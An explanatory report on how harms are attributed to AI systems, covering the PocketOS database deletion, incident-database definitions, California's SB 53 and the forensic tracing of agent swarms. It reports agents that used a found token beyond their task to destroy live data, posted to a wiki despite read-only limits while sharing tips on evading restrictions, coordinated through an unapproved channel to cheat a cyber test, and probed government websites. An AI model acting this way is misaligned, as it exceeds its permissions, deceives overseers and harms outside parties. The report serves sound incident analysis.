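# Harm attributed to deployed AI systems: how it is established, and how one large incident changes risk estimates

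## What is an attributed AI harm, and what makes it a tail risk?

An attributed AI harm is damage or injury that investigators have traced, with a stated degree of confidence, to the action of a particular AI system. Tracing it takes computer forensics, law and statistics. Insurers, regulators and forecasters estimate future losses partly from attributed harms. Many of these harms are modest, such as a court filing with invented citations or an account suspended without good reason. A tail risk is the chance of a rare event large enough to cause more harm than all the ordinary events combined.

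### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, an American company whose software car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks in several steps by running commands and using other software. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool from Anysphere, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for trials, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send a delete command to Railway, the firm that hosted PocketOS's data. The command deleted a storage volume that held both the live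 data and the backups. This took nine seconds. The newest copy that Crane could restore was three months old. The next day, rental firms had no record of customers who arrived to collect cars.

Three separate questions arise here, and people often confuse them. Identification means establishing which AI system, run by whom, took the action. The delete command alone was little help, since Railway's interface treats a valid token the same way whether a person, a script or an agent presents it. But *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's account for Railway, accepts that an agent made the call, even though the company had some reason to contest Crane's story. Crane also relies on a written "confession" in which the agent listed the rules it had broken. That is weaker evidence, because a language model will produce a plausible explanation on request whether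 or not it matches what happened inside the model.

Causal attribution means establishing that the system's action caused the harm or contributed to it. The usual test, called the but-for test, is whether the harm would have happened without that action. PocketOS would almost certainly have kept its database that Friday if the agent had not sent the command. But the same test also identifies other causes. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it turned out to give authority over the whole account. Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, while the interface the agent used deleted data immediately. The command also deleted the backups. Changing any of these conditions would have changed what happened on Saturday, so the agent's action was one cause among several.

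The agent caused some harm, but it is less clear how much. Crane first reported that three months of bookings were gone. Abdelwahab later wrote that Railway had recovered the database, that it keeps separate disaster backups off site, and that the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. One can safely attribute a badly disrupted weekend and a lot of manual reconstruction to the agent, but not a permanent loss of the data.

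Responsibility is the legal or institutional decision about who must answer for the harm, and parties who agree on what happened can still disagree about it. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway and put off the question of Anthropic's share. Some social media users blamed Crane for giving the agent too much access. He replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it," according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*. Abdelwahab conceded that Railway's set-up process had not made it obvious which scope a token should have, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* interpreted his post as an admission of some culpability. Crane wrote that he had contacted lawyers.

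An attributed harm is therefore one for which investigators have made the first two findings, identification and causal attribution, to a stated degree of confidence. The third finding is not required. PocketOS easily meets this definition because production databases rarely disappear on their own. When a harm is common even without AI, as road crashes are, the but-for test may give no clear answer for any single case. Investigators then need the base rate, which is how often the harm occurs among comparable people or activities without the AI system, and the relative risk, which is the rate with the system divided by the rate without it.

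### From one case to an expected loss

In this report, an incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system is linked to actual harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Measuring risk from either also requires the exposure, which is the amount of use over which to count incidents, such as miles driven by automated cars or years of use by a chatbot's customers. Frequency is the expected number of incidents per unit of time or exposure. Severity is the size of the harm in one incident. Expected loss is frequency multiplied by average severity.

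An example with invented numbers shows why the average can mislead. Suppose 10,000 companies use a coding agent for a year, and it causes two incidents per 1,000 company-years, or 20 in total. Nearly all incidents are cheap to fix, but one in a thousand is a disaster.

| Type of incident (all figures invented) | Share of incidents | Loss per incident | Contribution to average severity |
|---|---|---|---|
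| Ordinary | 999 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $9,990 |
| Extreme | 1 in 1,000 | $100 million | $100,000 |
| All incidents | | | $109,990 |

The expected loss is 20 times $109,990, or about $2.2 million a year. About 91% of that comes from an event that happens on average once in fifty years. Suppose an analyst has ten years of records, covering 200 incidents. The chance that none of them is extreme is 0.999 to the power of 200, or about 82%. In that case the analyst estimates the expected loss at $200,000 a year, which is too low by a factor of eleven. If the records include one extreme event, a plain average gives about $10.2 million a year, which is more than four times the true expected loss.

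Statisticians call a distribution of severity heavy-tailed when rare extreme events account for much of the expected loss. In the standard models, a single number, the tail index (alpha), determines how fast the probability of an event falls as its severity rises, and a lower alpha means a heavier tail. Attributed incidents are so few that each one matters a lot to the risk estimate. It is difficult to correctly update the estimate held before an incident (the prior) to get the estimate after it (the posterior).

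### What the databases count as an incident

Estimating how often AI incidents occur requires a definition of "AI incident". According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. In the slides *Our First 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), the AI Incident Database explained that it chose the word "incident" because "accident" and "failure" leave out intended harms, while "hazard" and "vulnerability" do not describe events.

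The AI Incident Database is a public archive whose human editors review submissions. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out its current rules, which cover alleged harm and alleged near harm, so an entry does not establish that anything happened as described. Editors apply a practical version of the but-for test, asking whether this particular harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the AI system. The system need not be the main cause, but it must play a part in the mechanism. For example, if ordinary access controls fail and expose employee data that a company had gathered for an AI programme, the editors leave the event out.

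The rules for near harm are stricter than the everyday idea of a near miss, because something outside the system must have prevented the damage. An event counts if a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously. It usually does not count if the robot detects its own fault and shuts down, because that safeguard is part of the system.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that sorts news stories by machine. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harms include injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. The monitor classes events that could plausibly lead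 to such harm separately, as hazards. Because it includes indirect harm, this definition requires the weakest causal link of those considered here, and read literally it could cover the leak of employee data that the AI Incident Database excludes. The PocketOS case meets both definitions. The monitor's machine-written entry, the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), classes it as an incident because the harm occurred and was not just possible. That entry still reports significant data loss, whereas the AI Incident Database's summary of the case (Incident 1469) mentions the recovery.

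*Adding Structure to AI Harm*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), provides a framework for analysts who code existing records. It separates tangible from intangible harms and grades them by how imminent they are, with a version adapted to the AI Incident Database. An earlier CSET coding scheme, which the AI Incident Database publishes with its tallies, asked analysts to name up to three responsible parties, meaning those with operational control over the system "causing harm". That phrase implies a closer causal tie than the OECD's "indirectly". The scheme also makes assigning responsibility part of identifying a harm. In the PocketOS case, analysts using it would arguably name the victim as a responsible party, since PocketOS was running the agent. Basic facts are also often missing. In the published tallies, analysts marked 41 incidents as harm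 caused, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear.

Differences in definitions and collection methods produce very different totals. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gives 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up from 233 in 2024 and fewer than 100 a year until 2022. It also reports that the OECD monitor's count peaked at 435 in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326 a month. At that average rate, the yearly total would be about 3,900, more than ten times the AI Incident Database's 2025 figure. The OECD's own page showed about 17,048 incidents and hazards combined, with entries as late as 16 September 2026.

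Additions to the AI Incident Database have continued to rise. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 148 new entries from May to July 2026, up from Atherton's earlier count of 108 for the three months to the end of January. These counts use the date of entry, and editors often add events long after they happened. Our World in Data also warns, in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), that figures for past years change. None of these totals is a frequency in the sense defined above. A rise of 55% in a year could reflect more dangerous systems, wider use or more eager reporters, and Atherton and McGregor caution against using incident counts to compare safety without a defensible measure of exposure.

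### Deployment and testing

The agent that deleted PocketOS's data was a commercial product that a customer was using, so the harm came from a deployed system even though the agent's task was in a staging environment. Cases that begin with the developer are harder to classify. Many of the agent incidents disclosed in 2026 started in training or evaluation and then reached live systems. In July, for example, OpenAI agents undergoing a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

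Whether such a case counts depends on the definition. The AI Incident Database normally excludes errors that stay inside testing and have no consequential use, but this exclusion doesn't apply if a real outside party is harmed. A failed attack can still qualify as near harm if a real target was in credible danger and something external stopped it. The OECD's definition includes "development", so the model need not have been released. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, defines "deploy" more narrowly. In the text reproduced by AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, and access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model does not count. The law's reporting duties still cover harm that arises during development or internal use.

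| Event | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A released product damages a customer's live system | Incident | Incident | Deployed; reportable only if the harm is grave enough |
| A model under evaluation damages an outsider's live system | Incident | Incident | Not deployed by that use; reportable only if the harm is grave enough |
| A model under evaluation puts an outsider in real danger, and outside intervention prevents harm | Near harm, recorded as an incident | Hazard | Generally not reportable, unless the model deceived its developer to get round controls |
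| A failure stays inside the test | Usually excluded | Hazard, if harm was plausible | As in the row above |

An escape from testing that harms an outsider therefore meets both databases' definitions of an incident, but it is not deployment harm in SB 53's sense. The distinction matters most when choosing the exposure, the denominator of a risk estimate. For an intrusion that began in an evaluation, the exposure is hours of testing, often under unusual instructions or permissions. Adding that intrusion to a released product's incidents and dividing by the product's user-years gives a rate that describes neither testing nor deployment. It is better to count the two separately and treat the test case as indirect evidence about the released model.

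### How large is large?

SB 53 also sets a threshold for the size of a harm. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Its definition of catastrophic risk concerns a single incident in which a model materially contributes to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or to more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. Property may be intangible, so lost data could count. Legislators chose these numbers, which don't mark a natural division between smaller and larger harms. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold for deaths and serious injuries at more than 100 people, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

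A large incident, accordingly, is a single event with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. This borrows the law's size limits and leaves out its other conditions, which are demanding. The statute covers only frontier models, trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the model must have done one of a few listed things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
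- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft in a human, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

If an incident like the PocketOS deletion caused a billion dollars in losses, it would count as large by size. It would meet the statute only if an agent that runs a command nobody asked for has "evaded" its user's control, and lawyers could argue that either way.

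As of early October 2026, no authority appears to have found that an AI incident met the full statutory test. PocketOS fell far short of it, with no injuries and its data recovered. However, the lack of a finding is only moderate evidence that no incident has met the test. Developers must report critical safety incidents, which include harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. But those reports are exempt from public records requests, and the first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. Although fifty deaths or a billion-dollar loss would be hard to hide, an AI system's part in them might go unnoticed much more easily.

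## How do investigators work out which AI system acted?

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The message claimed that the writer remembered seeing someone who matched a description near the scene, and nothing in its wording suggested that a machine had written it. Anderson (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them, and then found it in the website's records, marked as spam. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and notified the police on 7 October, 81 days after it was sent.

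Identifying an AI system can mean establishing whether a machine acted at all, which company's model it was, whether that company or a customer was running it, or which version and session produced the action. Evidence that answers one of these questions often does not answer the next. In Philadelphia, Anthropic could identify the model and the task from its own records, while the police had only a web form.

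### Kinds of evidence

Investigators mostly work with six kinds of evidence, and each has its own way of leading them to the wrong system.

| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Provider logs | Which model ran, in which session, and what it did | Logs may be incomplete, and the company under suspicion usually holds them |
| Network addresses | Which organisation registered the address that a request came from | A cloud firm rents its addresses to many customers, and a relay hides the original sender |
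| Account names | What an agent or a person chose to call itself | Anyone can type any name, and a model can be wrong about its own identity |
| Timing | Whether two streams of activity start and stop together | An outside event, such as an outage, can affect unrelated systems at once |
| Shared targets | Whether two groups of agents wanted the same information | Different companies may use the same public test questions |
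| Behavioural likeness | Whether two groups of agents used similar methods | Similar models may find the same method, and people can copy a published one |

Logs from the provider, the company that runs the model, are the best of these because they record the action itself. But there can be a lot of logs to search. CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI was going through roughly 50 petabytes of data to find out what its agents had done. By then, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations and had already said that the review would take months.

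The other five kinds are traces that outsiders can often find without the provider's help. Each is weaker on its own, so outside investigators try to combine several.

### What different levels of access allow

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) proposes a process model for investigating AI systems after an incident. It is organised by the investigator's level of access, because investigators with different access can draw different conclusions from the same incident. The three levels are white-box, grey-box and black-box, which mean roughly full, partial and no access to the AI model. The table below refers to a model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training.

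| | Full access | Partial access | No access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical investigator | The model's owner | A business that uses another company's model | A regulator or outside response team |
| What they can collect | Weights, training data and all logs | Logs, prompts, retrieved documents and records of the agent's actions | Inputs, outputs and timing |
| What they can preserve | Signed copies of the weights and data | Dated copies of records that keep changing | Transcripts and the reported version number |
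| How they can analyse it | Compare weights and trace behaviour to training data | Reconstruct the sequence of events and replay inputs | Probe the system, or a substitute for it |
| What they can report | A detailed causal account | A partial reconstruction with probabilities | A description of behaviour, with low confidence |

The paper illustrates this with an invented case. An AI assistant at a financial advice firm steers clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The provider traces the behaviour, with high confidence, to poisoned examples in the model's fine-tuning data. The firm has its own logs and finds that a suspicious document in the assistant's reference store does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, which gives it a medium-confidence finding. The regulator can show that the behaviour is systematic but cannot tell whether it came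 from the model or from the inputs.

Most of this concerns why a system misbehaved, which is harder to establish than which system acted. Partial access is often enough to identify the system. If a firm's log shows its own agent sending a command at the second in question, the firm doesn't need the model's weights to know which system sent it.

Evidence also disappears at different speeds. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list nine layers of evidence, from the memory of the chips that run the model, which may be overwritten within a single request, to the training data, which is the most stable. Investigators should first collect the shortest-lived evidence they can reach. But the short-lived layers usually survive only if someone arranged to record them beforehand, and the long-lived ones usually stay with the provider. The party that first suffers the harm is therefore often badly placed to explain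 it. Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act addresses part of this problem by requiring high-risk AI systems to support automatic logging, although the Act's obligations take effect in stages.

Outsiders may also be testing a different system from the one that acted if the provider has since updated or retired the model. As a remedy, the paper proposes "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped record that ties an observed behaviour to a particular model version and its settings. Even with the right version, failing to reproduce the behaviour proves little, because a model may respond differently to the same input.

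Dehghantanha and Homayoun call their workflow a first scaffold and have not tested it on a set of real investigations. Their example is fictional, including its confidence levels, so those levels don't measure how often such findings are right.

### The DSEWiki case

The best-documented case of outsiders identifying an AI system involves DSEWiki, a German-language programming wiki about 25 years old. On 4 September 2026, four researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, published evidence that AI agents had been using it as a message board. Their report, collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, describes agents that had to answer timed questions using the web. They were supposed to have read-only access to the internet, but they posted on the wiki, sharing answers and advice on getting past their restrictions. Posting began on 24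 May and became heavy from 16 June, with about 13,000 edits in the following week.

The researchers had no access to the model, but people had edited DSEWiki only 20 times in the previous decade, so almost any burst of activity there needed a special explanation. The researchers also published their data, which Willison, a software developer, turned into a searchable database.

Accounts had names such as "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26". Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet* reports that about half of the names seemed to refer to OpenAI. The names are a useful lead but would be poor evidence alone, because a prankster could have chosen the same ones. Some agents on this site also tried to impersonate an administrator. The dates in the names were misleading too. Each agent had apparently been told a different, randomly assigned date, so "Mar26" did not mean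 that the account was active in March.

Of about 17,000 edits that seemed to come from agents, 98.5% came from IP addresses belonging to Microsoft Azure, a cloud computing service. OpenAI uses Azure heavily, and collusion.wiki describes it as the leading AI company that relies on Azure most. But Azure has many other customers, and an address registered to Azure doesn't show which of them was using it. The addresses therefore make companies that mainly use other clouds less likely sources of the edits, but they don't establish that OpenAI was the source.

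Within several minutes of an edit, the same page was usually requested by ChatGPT-User, the tool OpenAI's models use to fetch web pages on demand. OpenAI publishes the tool's addresses, so outsiders can check whether a request came from it. The researchers counted 380,901 requests from those addresses in June alone. An ordinary ChatGPT user could also trigger a request by asking about a page, but it is hard to see why ordinary users would keep asking about obscure new pages on a dormant wiki minutes after they were written. These requests are probably the strongest single piece of outside evidence that the agents were running on OpenAI's models.

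From 21 June, 13 new IP addresses visited the wiki with browsing patterns that looked human. A public registry lists their address blocks under "OpenAI OpCo, LLC". The researchers attributed another 42 addresses to OpenAI employees because their behaviour was very similar. The agents stopped posting on 22 June, apart from some edits on 1 and 2 July. The visits suggest that OpenAI staff had noticed the activity, and the timing suggests that someone intervened. Neither proves who was running the agents, because OpenAI might instead have been investigating a customer's misuse and cut it off.

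The researchers separately considered whether an outside customer might have run OpenAI's models on rented Azure machines, and gave several reasons for doubting it. The agents used more than 3,700 different names over six weeks, an expensive operation for an outsider. Their tasks looked like training or evaluation exercises, but the researchers could not find them in any public set of tests. Some of the agents' conduct would probably also have triggered the safeguards OpenAI applies to outside use. These arguments are reasonable, but they depend on assumptions about what customers can afford and what safeguards catch. The evidence that the agents ran on OpenAI's models was stronger than the evidence that OpenAI was operating them.

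The researchers called their findings preliminary. They could read the agents' posts but not their chain of thought, the working text a model writes before it acts. They could not tell whether the agents were in training or being tested.

### From first response to confirmation

OpenAI did not immediately accept the finding. The company told the news site TechCrunch that it had not been allowed to examine the report before publication and that it was now reviewing it, Gulf News reported. OpenAI also objected to the word "hacking", according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668*.

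OpenAI confirmed on 5 September, a day after publication, that its agents had appropriated wiki sites as impromptu message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident', need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026). The company wrote on X that "our agents wrote to several internet sites", as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents hacked a German wiki, posted 18,000 times* (2026). OpenAI had the logs, and a company has little reason to admit this falsely. The phrase "our agents" also makes the outside-customer explanation much less likely.

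OpenAI did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about what it had known or why it had waited. Reuters had reported that OpenAI officials learned of the incident "weeks ago", whereas the visits to the wiki point to June. Both could be true if the staff who looked at the pages did not tell senior people until later. The confirmation also did not name a model version. The Indian Express wrote that the underlying model seemed to differ from the one behind the Hugging Face intrusion, but the researchers' own summary says only that this was a different swarm of agents, and two swarms can run on the same model.

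DSEWiki shows that outsiders can correctly identify the company behind a group of agents, but not how often they do. A company has good reason to confirm a correct finding once the evidence is public, but many other attributions may never be clearly confirmed or refuted.

### How to combine several clues

Bayes' rule gives a way to add up evidence of this kind. The analyst starts with prior odds, which express how likely the suspected company is before the new evidence. Each clue then has a likelihood ratio, the probability of seeing that clue if the company ran the agents divided by the probability of seeing it if someone else did. The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratios:

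posterior odds = prior odds × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × ratio 3

All the numbers in this example are invented. An analyst finds agent traffic on an obscure website and suspects a company that has already admitted to running a similar swarm elsewhere. The prior odds that the company ran these agents are 1 to 4, or 20%. The agents were active in the same weeks as the known swarm (a likelihood ratio of 3), sought the same unusual data (10) and used similar methods (2). Multiplying gives 1/4 × 3 × 10 × 2 = 15, or odds of 15 to 1, which is a probability of 15/16, or about 94%.

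This calculation is valid only if each ratio takes account of the clues already counted. Suppose both groups of agents were working through the same list of questions, published that spring. Any company's agents would then look for the same data, at about the same time and in much the same way. Once the analyst has counted the shared targets, the timing and the methods add nothing, so their ratios fall to 1 and only the factor of 10 is left. The odds become 1/4 × 10 = 2.5, or about 71%. The chance of blaming the wrong company rises from about 6% to about 29%, even though the traffic is the same.

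The result also depends on the prior odds. If the analyst had started with odds of 1 to 40, perhaps because many companies were running such agents, even the full product of 60 would give a probability of only 60%.

The clues in the DSEWiki case were better than those in this example in one respect, because they would fail for different reasons. A hoaxer can invent a name but would find it much harder to produce hundreds of thousands of requests from OpenAI's own addresses, so the names and the page requests together are much stronger evidence than either alone. But a likelihood ratio compares two particular explanations. The names, the Azure addresses and the page requests are all about as likely if a customer was running OpenAI's models as if OpenAI was. Their likelihood ratios for those two explanations are therefore close to 1, and more clues of the same sort would not have helped distinguish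 between them.

### Fainter traces

After OpenAI confirmed the DSEWiki case, researchers could compare other activity with it. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) did this for Transluce, an AI research organisation, in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*. Using records from a public web-scanning service, they found that agents had tried to break into three providers of public data while doing ordinary research tasks. They saw no sign that any attempt had succeeded, but warned that the public records were incomplete.

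The researchers linked the probing of two of the three sites, Data USA (28 May) and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (20 and 21 June), to the DSEWiki swarm based on shared targets, tactics and timing. They did not link the swarm to the University of New Mexico's digital library, which agents probed on 25 and 26 May. The DSEWiki agents were also active then, so the researchers evidently did not treat timing alone as enough.

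The link to Data USA should probably count for less than three separate matches, because shared targets, tactics and timing are the clues most likely to overlap, as in the invented example. The Australian link gained outside support on the day the report came out, when Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI agents had infiltrated several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. Cable and colleagues thought this probably overlapped with the incident they had described.

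They also graded their evidence by date, with higher confidence in agent activity from 6 March 2026 onwards. They connected the later part of this activity to the wiki partly because the traffic collapsed on the same day as the wiki activity. They had only moderate confidence about bursts of requests in November 2025, and were less sure that the same agents were responsible. They suggested that the agents might have learned the behaviour over one or more training runs, but wrote that the evidence "is consistent with, but does not prove" this.

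A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) described two more failed attempts. On 17 June, agents made more than 200,000 requests to a website of the US Department of Education. More than 10,000 of these contained a tag beginning with "oai". The tag points towards OpenAI, but it is a self-description and has the same weakness as an account name. Nearly all of the tagged requests matched one question in DeepSearchQA, a set of test questions that Google had published. The match helps to explain what the agents were doing but is little evidence of who ran them, because companies can use tests published by other companies.

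The other target was Library and Archives Canada, which received 899 requests on 28 May and 9 June, 13 of them carrying attacks. Cable and colleagues wrote that they "do not confidently attribute" these to OpenAI, although the tactics resembled those of agents they had attributed to the company. Their caution seems right, because similar models given similar tasks could easily behave alike, and nothing reported about the Canadian requests is as distinctive as the page-fetching traffic at DSEWiki.

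Other findings from this period are also tentative. Fortune (2026) reported more websites with activity from agents "seemingly built by OpenAI", and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described volunteers who kept finding new ones. Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (*Rogue Agents Investigation*, 2026) spent 48 hours examining public data for the security firm Asymmetric Security. They could not rule out that agents had reached sensitive data, because some of the records were erased or inaccessible.

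The number of cases attributed to each company partly reflects where people have looked. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, checked its own sites and announced on 5 October that it had found edits and failed attacks by agents it "believes" OpenAI operated. According to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026), the foundation had focused its investigation on OpenAI's agents. That was sensible after DSEWiki, but a search based on the known habits of one company's agents will mostly find that company's agents. The Indian Express noted that agents linked to Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI had also been involved in breaches since May.

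### Investigating from inside

Independent investigators got a much closer view of the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026. OpenAI brought in staff from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI. Since the company involved was already known, the investigators could examine which agents had done what and how they had worked together.

Greenblatt (2026) summarised the findings for Redwood in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents, each in a separate test environment, had communicated through a channel that OpenAI had not approved and coordinated over several days to cheat on a cybersecurity test. About 700 of them took part in the attack, according to the timeline in collusion.wiki. The DSEWiki researchers could count only the names that agents had given themselves, and one agent might have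 used several. They also could not see the agents' reasoning, which the inside team could study. Reasoning text helps investigators reconstruct events, but like the PocketOS agent's "confession", it may not be accurate.

By Dehghantanha and Homayoun's definitions, an investigator who has only the records of an agent's actions and messages has partial access, even when reading them in the provider's offices. Full access would also include the model's weights and training data.

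The inside investigation also depended on OpenAI in ways that the outside one did not. OpenAI set the period under study as 7 to 13 July. METR (2026) stated that the published text left out important information because the parties could not agree on how to describe it, and Redwood Research published the same warning. The investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to further comments from OpenAI. They did not see OpenAI's own report before it came out, and checking its claims was not part of their job. OpenAI's internal inquiry was still going on, so the company's understanding was changing while the investigators worked.

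Readers can have good confidence in what the investigators say they saw, but much less confidence that they saw everything relevant. For example, the final reports from METR and OpenAI did not explicitly mention the wiki, whose main activity had ended in June, before the agreed period began. Mowshowitz (2026) claims in a commentary, *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, that OpenAI kept the wiki out of the investigation. The dates alone would have excluded it, whether or not anyone intended that. Outsiders with far less access made the case public.

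### Delays in telling those affected

When only the provider can identify an agent, the people affected have to wait for the provider to look and then tell them. In Philadelphia, Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and another nine to inform the police, who called the delay unacceptable.

The delay was also long in Australia, where an OpenAI agent got into a Medicare portal in June. CPO Magazine reported that the government did not hear of this until September, and that people believed it was the first time an AI agent acting independently had breached a national government's system. The published dates are less precise than those for Philadelphia, so it is unclear how much of the delay was OpenAI finding the intrusion and how much was OpenAI reporting it. That difference matters for judging the company's conduct.

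The total delay matters more for identification, because while a victim waits, its server logs may expire and the provider may replace the model. Wikimedia also found heavy traffic from the suspected agents at the time of a partial outage in May. The foundation announced this about five months later and says only that the traffic "may have contributed" to the outage.

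## How can it be shown that the system caused the harm?

Investigators can know which AI system acted and still not know whether it caused the harm. For example, to attribute Wikimedia's partial outage to the agents on its sites, they would have to apply the but-for test by working out whether the outage would have happened without the agents' traffic.

A claim that one particular event caused another is a claim of actual causation. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) contrasts such claims with general ones like "smoking causes lung cancer", which usually rest on evidence from many cases. The but-for test is the standard legal test of actual causation, and it works well when every cause was necessary, as at PocketOS.

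### Where the but-for test fails

The test gives the wrong answer when a harm has several causes and each was enough by itself. Suppose lightning strikes a dry forest just as an arsonist drops a lit match, and either would have burned the forest down. Removing just one of them would not have prevented the fire, so the test implies that neither caused it.

It also fails when one cause takes effect first and stops another from doing so, which philosophers call pre-emption. In Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock arrives first. Her throw broke the bottle, even though Billy's rock would have broken it a moment later. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, describe a military drone that bombs a refugee camp by mistake, when rebels were about to attack the camp and kill everyone in it. Few people would say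 that the drone did the refugees no harm.

Finally, a harm may result from many small contributions, more than were needed to cause it. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) gives the example of a candidate who wins a vote 11 to 0, where no single vote made a difference to the result. The Wikimedia outage could be similar if thousands of requests overloaded a server, since removing any one request would not have prevented the outage.

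### Repairing the test

Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a definition that deals with these cases. The analyst first lists the relevant facts and how each depends on the others. An event is a cause of the harm if both happened and, with some of the other facts held as they really were, the harm would not have happened without the event. The cause must also include nothing unnecessary, so if dropping a cigarette started a fire, "dropping a cigarette and sneezing" is not the cause.

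In the bottle example, the analyst holds fixed that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. Given that, the bottle would have survived if Suzy had not thrown, so her throw was a cause. Billy's throw was not a cause, because Suzy's rock would have shattered the bottle whether or not he threw. The same reasoning applies to the drone case when the analyst holds fixed that the rebels killed nobody.

Earlier versions of the definition let the analyst imagine changes to the other facts, such as Billy not throwing. Halpern's 2015 version only lets the analyst hold those facts at their real values. This changes the result for the forest fire. The forest still burns if either the lightning or the match remains, so the cause is the two together, and each is part of it.

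Lawyers have a similar tool, the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright developed. Under this test, an event is a cause if it belonged to a set of existing conditions that was enough to produce the harm, but would not have been enough without that event. The match, the dry wood and the oxygen were together enough for a fire, but the wood and oxygen alone were not, so the match was a cause. By the same reasoning, the lightning was also a cause. According to *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020), Wright calls this weak necessity, because it ignores any other set of conditions that would also have been enough.

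The weakness of the NESS test is that "sufficient" is ambiguous. Billy's accurate throw looks sufficient to break a bottle, and if it was, he counts as a cause too under the test. Halpern argues that a formal model avoids this kind of ambiguity. His *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) shows that a formal version of the NESS test agrees with the Halpern-Pearl definition under certain conditions, which held in every example he and Pearl had considered.

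Two analysts who apply the formal definition of cause to slightly different models of the same event can still reach opposite conclusions, and the definition does not determine whose model is better. Halpern considers this an advantage because people then argue about how the world works instead of what "cause" means. But in an AI incident, often only the provider has the facts needed to choose between models.

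### When any two of ten agents are enough

AI agents increasingly work in groups, and the but-for test can fail to identify any member as a cause of the harm. Suppose that ten agents have access to a company's payment system, which crashes if at least two of them send it a faulty command. The table compares the case where all ten send the command with the case where two send it and the other eight are ready to replace any sender that stops.

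| Test | All ten act | Two act, eight stand by |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test, one agent at a time | No agent is a cause | No agent is a cause |
| NESS test | Each of the ten is a cause | Each of the two that acted is a cause |
| Halpern's 2015 definition | Any nine agents together are a cause, so each agent is part of one | Each of the two that acted is a cause |

Removing one agent would not prevent the crash, whether two agents acted with the rest on standby or all ten acted. The NESS test still counts every agent that acted as a cause, because any two active agents are enough to crash the payment system and one alone is not. Halpern's definition lets the analyst hold the standby agents idle, as they really were. If only two agents acted, removing one then leaves a single active agent, and the payment system survives. If all ten acted, there are no standby agents to hold idle, and the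 analyst must remove nine agents to prevent the crash.

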